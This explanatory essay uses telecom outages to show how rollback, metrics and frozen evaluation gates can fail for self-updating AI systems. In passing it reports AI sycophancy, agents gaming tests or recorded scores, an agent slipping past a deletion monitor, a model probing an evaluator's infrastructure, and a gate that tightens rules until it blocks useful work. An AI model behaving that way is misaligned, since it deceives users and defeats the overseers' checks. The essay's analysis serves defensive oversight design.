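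Laboratory tests had not revealed the problem. The next piece of equipment lacked the controls to contain the error and passed the faulty traffic on. This triggered "protect mode", an automatic response meant to keep a failure from spreading to other systems. Protect mode cut the radio towers off from the systems that handle voice and 5G data, and by 2:45 a.m. the network had disconnected every device.

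The outage affected more than 125 million registered devices, blocked over 92 million voice calls, and prevented more than 25,000 emergency calls to 911. Phones that had lost their normal service could still reach 911 through another company's towers, but not through AT&T's.

Engineers took nearly two hours to reverse the change. They gave priority to FirstNet, the network for emergency services, and had its infrastructure working again by 5 a.m. AT&T said three-quarters of its mobile customers could connect around that time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AT&T Network Outage* (2024).

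But a phone has to register with the network before it can get service, and all the disconnected phones tried to register at once, which overloaded the registration systems. Engineers shut off access to congested systems and rebooted equipment, but registrations did not return to normal until 12:30 p.m., and calls continued to fail after that. AT&T announced at 2:10 p.m. that it had restored service to everyone, but the FCC found that some 911 calls failed throughout the afternoon. Full recovery took at least twelve hours.

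AT&T restored the old configuration after about two hours, but customers waited up to ten more hours because the rollback did not restore the registrations that protect mode had wiped out. AT&T had a protective response that could disconnect every customer, but it had not prepared for all of them reconnecting at once. Within 48 hours, the company found and corrected other equipment that lacked the same controls. It also changed its procedures so that maintenance cannot begin until someone confirms that the required peer review has taken place.

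Developers of AI agents could run into the same problem. If an automatic safeguard stopped every agent at once, they might all restart together, reload their memories and retry their unfinished tasks. It would be sensible to practise the restart beforehand and to bring users back in groups, starting with those who most need the service.

### What rollback leaves behind in an AI system

Saved weights are the easy part, and OpenAI went back to an earlier GPT-4o in this way in April 2025. The number of harmful responses before such a rollback is roughly

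rate of harm × requests per day × days until the rollback

Suppose a faulty update to a service with Tab's 400 million daily requests gives a harmful response once in a million times, and the developer notices after a day. By then users have received about 400 harmful responses. If restoring the previous version then takes five minutes, they receive one or two more. Faster detection would therefore prevent far more harmful responses than faster restoration, though neither can undo the ones users have already received.

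| What the faulty version affected | What the developer can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Reload the last good checkpoint | Later versions trained from the faulty one |
| Memory | Restore a snapshot | Skills, summaries and caches derived from bad entries |
| Payments, deletions and other actions | Reverse or compensate for them where possible | Losses, and what other people did in response |
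| Code in users' projects | Warn the users | Flaws that nobody finds |
| Private data sent to others | Ask the recipients to delete it | Copies |
| Models trained on its outputs | Retrain without those outputs | Models whose makers don't know where their data came from |
| Users' beliefs | Publish a correction | The beliefs of people who never see it |

Wei and colleagues give examples of physical losses that rollback does not undo. Restoring a robot's old software changes its future movements but does not reverse wear or an injury, and restoring a hospital's software does not bring back a missed chance to treat a patient. If several teams share a faulty procedure, the developer has to find everyone who uses it, withdraw the affected versions and repair the work that depended on them.

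Restoring only one part of the system, such as the weights, can create a combination that nobody has tested. The old weights may have passed every evaluation with the memory they had then, but they would now read notes that a later version wrote. A developer should therefore restore matching versions of the weights, memory and scaffold, or test the new combination before using it.

The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls rollback the rarest capability among the agent systems it covers. It distinguishes reverting a stored fact, repairing a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world, the last of which is the rarest. Most of the systems keep no record of which decisions a memory entry influenced, so if an entry turns out to be false or planted by an attacker, there is no list of decisions to repair.

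### Versioned memory

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) makes an agent's long-term memory reversible. Each time the agent writes to memory, the software adds the event to a permanent log, saves a snapshot of the entire memory, and marks the new version as current. To roll back, it restores an earlier snapshot and marks that as current, and the agent can then read only what its memory contained at that point. Users can describe the version they want in ordinary language, and the software looks for it by searching short descriptions of what changed in each version. This is convenient but adds a risk of restoring the wrong version.

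One study tested whether an agent could answer questions and summarise its history as if later interactions had never happened. The agent did this substantially better than agents relying only on prompting or only on retrieval. The test measures whether the agent stops using the later information, not whether it becomes safer.

Restoring an agent's whole memory to an earlier version discards sound entries along with false ones. If the agent saved a false entry on Monday and has saved 200 sound ones since, going back to Sunday's version loses all 200. Google's Vertex AI service can restore a single entry instead, but any later entries influenced by the false one would remain. This problem resembles a verification collision, but is harder because memories have no map of neighbours to narrow the search.

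Su and colleagues do not try to undo effects outside the memory. Restoring a snapshot also would not remove a lesson already trained into the model's weights.

### Agents built on an event log

An agent can make it possible to trace what a bad entry influenced by recording everything. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, software that uses an append-only log as the agent's primary record. The log stores every model response, tool call and rule change as an event, along with what produced it and usually which earlier event triggered it. The software calculates the agent's current state by replaying the log from the beginning.

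A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the software saves each response and reuses it when replaying the log. The log also records any change an agent makes to its own rules, so an operator can reconstruct the agent as it was before the change.

The operator can also copy the log up to a chosen event and continue from there under different rules. In a run of 200 steps, changing one setting at step 150 requires new model calls only from that step on. The operator could test an agent's proposed change to itself this way, comparing the result with the original run. New model calls vary by chance, though, so one run of each version would prove little. Nakajima says the design makes this possible but has not tested it on a self-improving agent. The demonstration is an investment research task on three companies. It has 671 events and 103 model calls, and it runs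 on previously recorded responses.

Such a log would fill much of the gap that *Always-On Agents* describes, because an operator could trace a false entry to the decisions that came after it. The trace may also include entries that had no effect on those decisions. If an agent read thirty notes before it wrote a plan, the log would list all thirty but not show which of them changed the plan. Rerunning that step several times without the suspect note would help to show whether that note made a difference.

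The log also doesn't capture effects outside the system. If a tool sends a payment, the original run transfers the money, but replaying the log reproduces only the record of the payment.

### Restoring without repeating

Rollback can cause new harm. Suppose an agent pays an invoice, then crashes, and the operator restores a checkpoint from just before the payment. The restored agent has no record of the payment and may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that several systems published that year address this danger. One of them, ACRFence, keeps a separate record of irreversible effects and checks it whenever someone restores the agent. Another, Planarian, stores a compensating action for each remote change, such as a refund for a payment, and runs these actions during a rollback. This method works only if a compensating action exists and succeeds.

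*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together but keeps a memory of the failed attempt, so that the agent can try something else. ChronoMem is meant to do the opposite. Keeping the memory makes sense after an ordinary mistake, which the agent might otherwise repeat. After a poisoned entry or a learned cheat, the operator would have to make sure that this memory did not bring the problem back.

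A developer can do some of this work before the agent acts. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that software tools declare how reversible their actions are. Existing labels do not directly state which action would reverse a given one, who has the authority to reverse it, what compensation would cost, or how long reversal remains possible. Even a good declaration has limits, because restoring a local file does not prove that a disclosure has been undone.

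If an action can be undone only for a limited time, the observation window has to end before that time runs out. For example, if a storage service keeps deleted files for 30 days, a developer who takes 40 days to discover a fault can no longer recover the first files deleted. A message that reveals a secret cannot be undone at all, so the check has to come before the agent sends it. For the same reason, Wei and colleagues recommend authorisation and physical or spending limits for consequential actions.

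## Where performance metrics fail as safety gates

Field trials and automatic rollback both rely on measurements to tell good changes from bad. Most of these are KPIs, which track service, and a change can do serious harm while every KPI stays normal or even improves. Operators can correct several of these measurement failures by counting differently or making test calls. An AI system that learns from its users' approval has a further problem, because training can produce behaviour that harms people and raises the approval score.

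### The Optus outage of September 2025

On 18 September 2025, a network change at Optus, Australia's second-largest telecommunications company, blocked most emergency calls in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales. The outage lasted almost 14 hours.

Optus was having 18 firewalls upgraded, and the first 15 upgrades succeeded, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus*. For the sixteenth, an Optus engineer had doubts about the procedure and isolated the equipment as a precaution. That is safe only if someone diverts the traffic first, and nobody did. According to an account by TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications association, of Kerry Schott's independent review for the Optus board, engineers at the contractor Nokia chose an old procedure that lacked the diversion step, and three peer reviews missed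 the omission. Nokia also rated the change as having no impact, so it skipped a deeper engineering review. None of the six previous upgrades to this type of firewall had involved isolating the equipment, so their success was no evidence that isolating it was safe.

Shortly after midnight the engineers locked a gateway, part of the equipment that carries voice calls. Ordinary calls failed briefly, and then phones registered with another gateway. But each emergency call needs a fresh registration, so the phone itself had to select another gateway, another company's network or another radio technology, and it often failed. Even successful calls could take 40 to 60 seconds to move to another network. According to iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on*, Schott thought people in an emergency were unlikely to wait that long in silence.

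People tried to call triple zero from 605 phone numbers, a figure some reports mistakenly give as the number of failures. Of these, 84 got through by another path inside Optus's network and 66 through a competitor's. The other 455, or 75 per cent, never connected. *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (Michael West Media, 2025) reports that the review linked two deaths to calls that did not connect. Chisholm, a government official, had earlier put the number at three in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*.

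Two days after the outage, Optus's chief executive, Stephen Rue, said the company had not noticed it because ordinary calls were connecting, national call volumes looked normal, and there was no alarm for emergency calls that failed to get through (iTnews, *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*).

According to the review, one alert fired within minutes of the start of the work and another about half an hour later. Nokia dismissed the first as a side effect of the planned change. Checks after the work showed call failure rates rising, but the engineers missed the increase, so at least one KPI moved without prompting any action.

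Surfing Complexity criticises the review for blaming these engineers without asking why they read the signals as they did, since alerts during maintenance are often ambiguous. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to any gate that relies on a tired engineer noticing a rising line at one in the morning. If the procedure had required a successful emergency call from the affected region before anyone left, the engineers would not have had to interpret the signals.

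The rollback worked well. Optus told Nokia to unlock the gateway at 2:20 p.m., and service returned within minutes. Nearly all of the harm came from the roughly 13 hours when Optus did not know that anything needed to be rolled back.

An AI assistant could fail in much the same way. Suppose it handles 10 million conversations a day, and in 5,000 of them the user is in danger. If an update makes it respond badly to three-quarters of those users, 3,750 conversations go wrong. That is less than 0.04 per cent of the total, so average satisfaction would barely change. The three results Cursor published from its A/B test of Composer were similar aggregate measures, and none would have detected such a failure.

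Australia's rules for emergency calls do not allow this sort of averaging. In July 2026 the communications regulator, ACMA (2026), took Optus Mobile to court, alleging that it breached its emergency-call obligations 1,005 times. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 for each breach, regardless of how many ordinary calls went through. The court has yet to decide the case.

### Averages

Optus measured emergency calls for the country as a whole, which hid a failure confined to a few regions. Combined measurements can also hide problems within a single base station. Mahimkar and colleagues plotted data speeds on five carrier frequencies, the separate radio bands on which a station transmits. On day 28 of their example, speeds rose on one frequency and fell on two others. They warn that a combined KPI could miss these changes.

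With three frequencies that carry equal numbers of users, the figures might be:

| | Before, Mbps | After, Mbps |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Frequency 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Frequency 3 | 20 | 24 |
| Average | 14 | 14 |

The average stays the same although two-thirds of users have slower service. In the AT&T data, the two frequencies that got worse were lower than the one that improved. Low frequencies reach further, so the users who lost speed may well have been those far from the mast, who already had slower connections.

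The choice of average matters too. CORNET lets engineers combine results by mean, median or weighted mean. The median is a sensible protection against freak readings, but it would not move if a change ruined service only at sites already in the worse half.

Mahimkar and colleagues recommend grouping stations by configuration as a remedy, but the number of groups soon becomes unmanageable. Their 4G network had 27 types of radio head, 13 types of carrier and 5 antenna modes, or 1,755 possible combinations. In a trial of a few hundred stations, most of these groups would contain few stations or none. Checking 20 KPIs in each group with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would also produce about one false alarm per group. An operator therefore has to decide in advance which few groups matter enough to have their own thresholds.

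For AI systems, the groups that matter are often small. An update might cut the rate of harmful answers from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent in English, which accounts for 95 per cent of conversations, but triple it to 3 per cent in all other languages. The overall rate would fall from 1 to 0.91 per cent, so a gate that checks only that rate would accept the update as a safety improvement.

### Failures that drop out of the count

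A KPI is a formula applied to counters, and the change under test can alter the counters. Base stations record each dropped call under a code for its cause, such as poor signal or a failed handover. A new software version may add codes. Mahimkar and colleagues point out that if the operator does not add the new codes to the formula, the before-and-after comparison leaves out every failure recorded under them.

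A KPI can improve while service gets worse if a software update changes how failures are recorded. For example, in a sample of 100,000 calls, the old software drops 1,000, a rate of 1 per cent. The new software drops 1,100 but records 400 of them under a new code. The old formula counts only the other 700 and gives a rate of 0.7 per cent. Dropped calls have risen by 10 per cent, but the KPI has improved by 30 per cent.

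This is a routine risk, because operations teams at AT&T added or modified KPI definitions every month, and these changes became much more frequent from September 2019 as the teams prepared for 5G. A simple check would catch many such errors. Each call should have exactly one recorded ending, so the normal endings and known failures should add up to the number of calls. In this example they would add up to 99,600, and the missing 400 would be a reason to stop the rollout until someone explained them.

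A self-updating agent can change what a monitor counts without anyone releasing new software. Suppose a developer counts how often an agent calls the standard tool for deleting files. The agent then writes itself a tool for tidying folders, which deletes files as one of its steps. The count falls to zero, although the agent is still deleting files. Codex wrote and kept its own tools in the simulated office, so an agent needs no unusual ability to do this. The developer should count deletions in the file system, where they can be counted whichever tool the agent uses.

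Performance data can also be missing because there is nothing to count. Engineers call a cell "sleeping" if it raises no alarm and appears healthy in the management system but serves phones poorly or not at all. For example, it may still broadcast its identity while a fault prevents phones from connecting. If the cell carries no calls, it cannot drop any, so its dropped-call rate is undefined (zero divided by zero).

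If the software leaves cells that serve no one out of the average, a breakdown can improve the KPI. For example, if ten cells handle 1,000 calls each, and nine drop 10 calls while a faulty one drops 50, the overall drop rate is 1.4 per cent. When the faulty cell stops serving anyone, the rate falls to 1 per cent.

An operator can watch for an unexpected lack of traffic, but this is slow in quiet places. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, a healthy cell that would normally have received three calls has about a 5 per cent chance of having received none. An alarm triggered at that point would be false far too often across a network of 100,000 cells. To reduce the chance to about one in a million, the operator would have to wait until 14 expected calls had failed to arrive, which would take seven hours in a cell that normally gets two calls an hour.

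The Optus outage had the same problem at both ends of the call. Telstra, another Australian operator, answers the country's emergency calls and passes them to the police, fire and ambulance services. It answers about 32,000 a day, so the 455 missing callers were roughly 2.4 per cent of a normal 14-hour total. Telstra told a parliamentary inquiry that this was within everyday variation, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. The calls that reached Telstra went through normally, so its systems showed no failures.

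The failed emergency calls never reached Optus's core emergency systems, and finding records of them elsewhere in the network took about 12 hours. On the afternoon of the outage, Optus told Telstra by text that only about 10 emergency calls appeared to be affected. By February 2026, Optus had cut the time needed to find such records to about 90 minutes, according to TelSoc (2026).

By asking clarifying questions, Composer became the AI equivalent of a sleeping cell, because its record looked better the less it did. User ratings also miss people who follow bad advice and then stop using the product. Developers should therefore track how much work the system does and how many users leave, and treat an unexplained fall in activity as a possible fault even if the error rate is low.

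### Good changes that look bad

A poor metric can also block changes that would help people. Roy and colleagues, who developed Veracity, give the example of an antenna change that doubles the number of users a cell serves from 5 to 10, while average data speed falls from 10 to 6 megabits per second. On that average, the change is a clear failure and an automatic verifier might undo it. But the total has risen:

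- before: 5 × 10 = 50 megabits per second
- after: 10 × 6 = 60 megabits per second

Veracity corrects for load by comparing users' speed after a change with what they would normally get in a cell that busy. In the simplest case, past data show that the cell delivers a total of 50 megabits per second however many people share it, so ten users should each get 5. If they get 6 after the change, it counts as a 20 per cent improvement.

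Whether that verdict is right depends on where the five new users came from. If they had no service before, the change has clearly done some good. If they came from a neighbouring cell that gave them 8 megabits per second each, the ten users' combined speed has fallen from 90 to 60 megabits per second, and the change is an improvement only if the users who stayed in the neighbouring cell gain enough to make up for the loss. Correcting for load does not settle this, so the operator has to look at both cells.

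The correction also has to suit the condition. It makes sense not to penalise a change for attracting extra users, since they are often a sign of success. But extra interference is usually damage, and correcting for it could hide a badly tilted antenna, as the earlier discussion of Veracity showed.

AI systems are just as easy to misjudge. As users come to trust a coding agent, they may give it harder tasks, so its success rate could then fall even as it becomes more useful. Similarly, the Enron email assistant seemed to become less safe as its messages became more sensitive.

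A metric that penalises honesty is more worrying. In Vaid's experiments, a gate based on tests passed would have recorded a failure each time Claude Opus 5.5 honestly reported the faulty test, and would have given a better score to an agent that cheated.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update had passed its metrics, but OpenAI had to withdraw it within days because the model had become sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

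The most detailed account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which Willison (2025), an independent software developer, compared to a good outage postmortem. It describes several kinds of check before a release:

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
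| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No problem that blocked the launch |
| A/B test | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | The small group who tried the model seemed to like it |
| Hands-on expert testing | How the model felt in use | Some testers thought it slightly "off" |

None of the checks that could block a launch measured sycophancy. People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time, and researchers there were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not part of the launch process. The expert testers did not name sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

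OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable metrics and expert testers' vague sense that something was wrong. It went with the metrics, and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI does not report how often expert testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine, so it is hard to know how much weight their doubts deserved. But they were at least a reason to delay the release for a few days and find out what the testers were reacting to.

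The A/B test measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery, so a larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Small samples limit trials of rare harms, but users saw sycophancy constantly, so sample size was not the problem here.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the following two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday the company began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new faults.

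Editing the instructions was faster than replacing the weights, so an edit contained the damage while the replacement went ahead. Timing the response would have been much harder with a system that updates itself continuously. Between Thursday and Sunday, a model on Composer's five-hour cycle would have gone through about 14 versions, each trained on reactions to the one before.

OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. According to the later account, the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

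Afterwards OpenAI said it would:

- add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process,
- treat problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good,
- give more weight to hands-on testing,
- in some cases let volunteers try a model before its general release, and
- announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

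The second of these commitments is the most important because testers' concerns can now be enough to stop a release, whereas OpenAI could previously override them if the numbers were good. OpenAI made the commitments within a week of the rollback, so they are evidence of what the company thought had gone wrong, not of how well the new process works.

### When the system learns from its own score

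Most of the network failures described so far are mistakes in measurement. The Optus gateway blocked emergency calls, but not because doing so improved a KPI. In the GPT-4o case, by contrast, users' approval both shaped the model and helped decide whether to release it, so the training pushed the model towards the kind of fault that would improve its A/B test results.

A small example shows how this works, and also how several harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. A user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. Honest criticism gets a thumbs-up 60 per cent of the time and praise gets one 80 per cent of the time. If a thumbs-up is worth 1 and a thumbs-down −1, the average rewards from approval are

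- honest criticism: 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2
- praise: 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

The developer also gives a reward w for an accurate answer, which only the criticism earns. Training then favours praise if

0.6 > 0.2 + w

which is to say, whenever w is below 0.4.

Suppose w starts at 0.5 and three separate improvements to the training each happen to reduce it by 0.05. Any one of them alone leaves w at 0.45, and the model stays honest. All three together reduce it to 0.35, and praise becomes the better strategy. A developer who tested each change by itself would find nothing wrong. The numbers are invented, but OpenAI describes this pattern. A gate therefore has to test the combined update, however carefully the developer has tested the parts.

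The A/B test then compares a version that gets 60 per cent approval on such questions against one that gets 80 per cent, and the second wins easily even though it is worse. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark. That may hold for an invalid tool call, which helps nobody, but it is much less convincing when users enjoy the fault.

The problem can also occur without training the weights. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, models that only read a record of what had pleased people before often repeated it, against the interests of the user or the business. OpenAI also reports that stored memory of users sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general.

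Mobile networks can have this problem too. A handover function that only minimises failures may increase ping-pongs, which are not part of its target. Engineers can make the same kind of mistake when they change settings by hand. Before the outage, Optus had cut the time a phone keeps trying to place an emergency call from 600 seconds to 10, because some Google Pixel phones could not reconnect after a failed emergency call and the regulator was concerned. The shorter timer appears to have made other phones less likely to find another network during the outage. Optus has since restored the 600-second setting.

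Those systems have few ways to go wrong, though, and an engineer can check every permitted handover setting beforehand. A language model can raise its approval in countless ways, including some that nobody has thought of, and training searches among them. The harder the developer optimises, the more likely training is to find a response that scores well for the wrong reason.

OpenAI's first proposed fix was to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery people tire of or advice they come to regret. But a user who grows dependent on a flattering assistant may stay satisfied for a long time. Long-term measures also take weeks to collect, so they cannot control a system that changes several times a day.

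### Safety indicators and test calls

Defenders of metrics can reasonably reply that these companies measured the wrong things. An operator can give emergency calls their own indicator and threshold, and check the indicator by placing test calls. Engineers call such a test an active probe because the operator creates the event being measured instead of waiting for a customer to do so.

After the outage, Optus began daily manual tests in every state and territory and round-the-clock monitoring of emergency-call failure rates, according to iTnews' *Optus takes on 450 staff to address triple zero crisis*. By February 2026 it was making about 2,000 test calls a day, spread over statistical areas much smaller than a state. In May, Optus (2026) reported that it had expanded its automated testing and set up a dedicated team to monitor the emergency service at all hours. The Department of Infrastructure's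 *Triple Zero service outage* (2025) raised the possibility of rules requiring network tests, including tests before an upgrade.

Optus's new testing would very probably have detected the September failure within about twenty minutes instead of 13 hours. If only a tenth of the 2,000 daily test calls came from the affected regions, there would be one about every seven minutes. With three calls in four failing, the chance of three tests in a row succeeding is 1 in 64. This assumes that Optus spreads its tests evenly through the day and that its test phones behave like customers' phones. The second assumption is doubtful, because laboratory tests for the Schott review found that Apple and Samsung phones responded differently when the gateway did not answer.

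Probes are the best remedy for missing data. A test call to a sleeping cell fails at once, however quiet the area, so the network operator doesn't have to wait to notice that 14 customers are absent. Probes also give each region or group its own result, which prevents a good average from hiding a local failure. But they use capacity. If all of Optus's test calls reached an emergency call operator at Telstra, they would add about 6 per cent to the normal load. Australian rules require companies to minimise non-genuine calls to the emergency number, so asking millions of customers to test their own phones would be a poor substitute.

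A developer could probe for sycophancy just as directly, for example by showing the model the same weak business plan many times, sometimes as the user's own work and sometimes as a stranger's, and comparing the answers. If an update raised the share of answers that praise the user's plan from 20 to 40 per cent, 200 tests on each version would show the difference clearly. That is far fewer than the millions of conversations needed to detect very rare harms, and the tests would fit easily into a five-hour release cycle.

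The indicator must also be able to stop a change. Failure rates were rising at Optus and expert testers were uneasy at OpenAI, but neither signal stopped the change. Averaging a safety score with other results would have the same problem, because an update's popularity could offset a bad score. Each safety indicator should have a minimum that an update must meet, however well it does on other measures. False alarms would sometimes delay a good change, but a delay does much less harm than a day without emergency calls.

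All of this works only for harms that someone has already named. Both companies had that advantage. People at OpenAI had talked about sycophancy, and subsidiaries of Optus's parent company had paid more than A$12 million in penalties over emergency calls during a November 2023 outage. Nobody can run a probe for a harm they haven't thought of, so the first evidence of it will often be a complaint.

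Complaints can describe a fault accurately, as five customers did when they told Optus that they could not reach the emergency number. Staff followed a script that asked about immediate danger, and they passed on none of the reports. In total, 455 callers could not get through, or about 90 for every report, so a company that waits for many complaints will act very late. Optus has since given its customer service staff a direct line to the team that monitors emergency calls. An AI service with hundreds of millions of users receives far more complaints than people can read, and would need software to pick out the few that describe something new and serious. Even then, complaints cover only harms that users notice and dislike, so they would miss flattery that users enjoy or do not recognize.

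Probes also offer little protection against optimisation once their results feed back into training. Rewarding a model for good scores on the business plans may make it more honest in general, or only more honest about business plans, and the score would rise either way. To tell which has happened, the developer needs other tests that were not used in training and that the system cannot change.

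## Evaluations the updating system cannot alter

A frozen evaluation is a gate whose tests, scoring and pass mark its owners can change but the updating system cannot. AT&T's teams, for example, revise their KPI formulas every month, but the handover function cannot edit the definition of a failed handover. An AI developer has to build that separation deliberately. The developer also faces two problems that operators hardly have. A test loses its value when successive versions keep taking it, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

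### Four things to freeze

An evaluation has four parts, and a system that controls any one of them can pass without getting better.

| Part | In the handover loop | For an AI system | What control over it would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | Real handovers by customers' phones | Questions and tasks | Dropping or memorising the hard ones |
| Scorer | Counters and the KPI formula | A program, person or other model that marks the answers | Marking failures as successes |
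| Pass mark | The target, such as a 2 per cent failure rate | Minimum scores and required gains | Lowering the bar |
| Authority to change the rest | The operator's staff and management system | Named people and their accounts | All of the above |

The handover loop's test items are live traffic, which the function influences whenever it moves the trigger, so they aren't fixed. In distributed SON, the same base station runs the function and keeps the counters, so no physical barrier separates the function from its scorer. They stay separate because the function can output only a trigger value. An agent that writes and runs code has no such limit, so the developer needs separate machines, accounts and file permissions.

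Wei and colleagues make a similar distinction for agents that rewrite their own scaffolds. An agent may revise the provisional checks it runs while working, but not the final assessment, which they define as including scoring, verification of outcomes and the records that determine the result.

Authority over the evaluation is the easiest part to lose without noticing. If the developer asks the system to write next month's questions, or uses the system's latest version to judge the answers, the system influences the gate without changing a protected file. Any AI judge should therefore be a fixed version that the updates don't change, and a named person should approve every change to the evaluation.

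### One update through the gate

Suppose a coding assistant produces a new version of itself every night. A sensible gate would work like this:

1. The update process submits a complete copy of the new version, with its weights, memory and scaffold, and can no longer change it. The gate computes a digital fingerprint of the files, so that the developer can later confirm that the version in service is the one that passed.
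2. The gate runs the copy in a sandbox with no route to the scorer, the answers or the live service. The copy hands in its work, and the scorer marks it on another machine. The gate then deletes the copy, including anything it stored in memory about the questions.
3. The reference version and the version now in service do the same tasks under the same conditions.
4. A fixed rule turns the scores into an acceptance or a rejection. If the gate rejects the new version, the current one stays in service.
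5. The gate records the fingerprint, the scores, the decision, and the versions of the test and scorer in a log that the system cannot edit.

The third step matters most over a long series of updates. Suppose the reference version refuses 99.4 per cent of harmful requests, the current version 98.7 per cent and the new one 98.2 per cent. The new version is only half a point worse than the current one and clears a minimum of 98 per cent. But the gate rejects it if the rule also forbids a fall of more than one point from the reference version.

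### A gate checked over every input

The decision in step 4 is ordinary software, so it can have bugs. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, describes a way to rule out some of them. The July paper covers an open-source system called Antahkarana, whose gate for changes to its own capabilities has to obey five rules:

- It adopts a change only for a strict, verified gain that has also passed adversarial testing, and never for a tie or a loss.
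- The system that proposes changes cannot edit the acceptance criteria.
- One step is enough to reverse any change it adopts.
- It adopts nothing on the strength of a stale test alone.
- It judges by externally verified correct answers, not by the model's confidence in them.

A checking program tested all 72 inputs that can reach a simplified model of the gate and found none that would break a rule. There are only 72 inputs because the simplified model covers just the logic of acceptance, not the AI system or its answers.

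A checker that always reports success would give the same result, so Soni also wrote five deliberately broken gates, one for each rule, and the checker has to catch all five. This is good practice for any safety test because it can expose a faulty test before an incident occurs.

Soni then ran the gate with real models. A small model's accuracy on questions kept out of the improvement process rose from 20 to 70 per cent after the gate adopted a strategy the system had proposed. The gate rejected one candidate that had only become more confident and another that had become less accurate. The gate adopted nothing on tasks that a capable model could already do.

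The paper doesn't give the number of questions, but a 50-point rise would be hard to attribute to chance even with only 20. However, this was one run with specific models, and Soni acknowledges that every number comes from the project's own test suite. The run shows that the gate can distinguish a large gain from an obvious fake, but most updates to a live product would bring much smaller changes.

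The exhaustive check proves that the modelled decision logic follows the five rules for every input within its scope, but the running code could still differ from the model. For another part of Antahkarana, Soni reduces this risk by replaying execution traces through the model. The model accepted a million legal traces and rejected one that broke the rules.

The check also cannot establish that the inputs are true. If a test wrongly reports a verified gain, the gate will follow all five rules and accept a useless or harmful update. Even a correctly reported gain may be due to chance. If "strict gain" is taken literally, 201 right answers out of 400 is a gain over 200, but a new version with an even chance of getting each answer right would score at least 201 about 48 per cent of the time.

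### Keeping the scorer out of reach

Self-improving programs have long needed an outside judge. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, rewrote its own problem-solving rules. But according to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would not need an outside judge because it would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement.

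Such proofs are out of reach for most real software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. The system is a coding agent that edits its own code while the weights of the underlying model stay fixed. It starts with one agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, the software picks a parent, which reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and builds it into a modified copy of itself. The software then tests the copy on a coding benchmark and adds it to the archive if it still works and can still edit code.

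After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20 per cent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

The agents could edit their own code but not the process that selected parents and maintained the archive. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future work to make that process editable. This would need care because an agent's chance of becoming a parent is roughly proportional to its score, with a preference for agents that have few offspring so far. If an agent that really solves 20 per cent of the tasks could set its recorded score to 100 per cent, it would, other things being equal, become a parent twice as often as an agent that solves 50 per cent and records its score accurately. Its descendants would inherit the edit. This could happen without any intention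 to deceive, because the process favours any edit that raises the recorded score.

Some models try to reach the system that scores them. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, once misconfigured a cyber test so that nobody could solve it, and the model taking it tried to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure from outside. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. The alert was as important as the barrier because it showed the institute that the test result needed a closer look.

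Soni's system restricts changes to its own safety policy more neatly. It must write each proposal in a notation that can express only policy rules, such as a threshold or a blocked category, and cannot refer to the machinery that judges proposals. The handover function is restricted in a similar way, since it can output only a trigger value. Software, not the proposer, determines whether a change makes the policy stricter or looser. A stricter rule can take effect automatically after testing, while a looser one needs a person's approval. Each proposal must also include a prediction of its effects, and the system closes the proposal if the prediction turns out wrong.

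In one demonstration, the system lowered its notification threshold from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59. A single change in that direction is sensible, but a system that needs supervision only to loosen its rules may tighten them until it blocks useful work. People should therefore review the accumulated tightening as well as any loosening.

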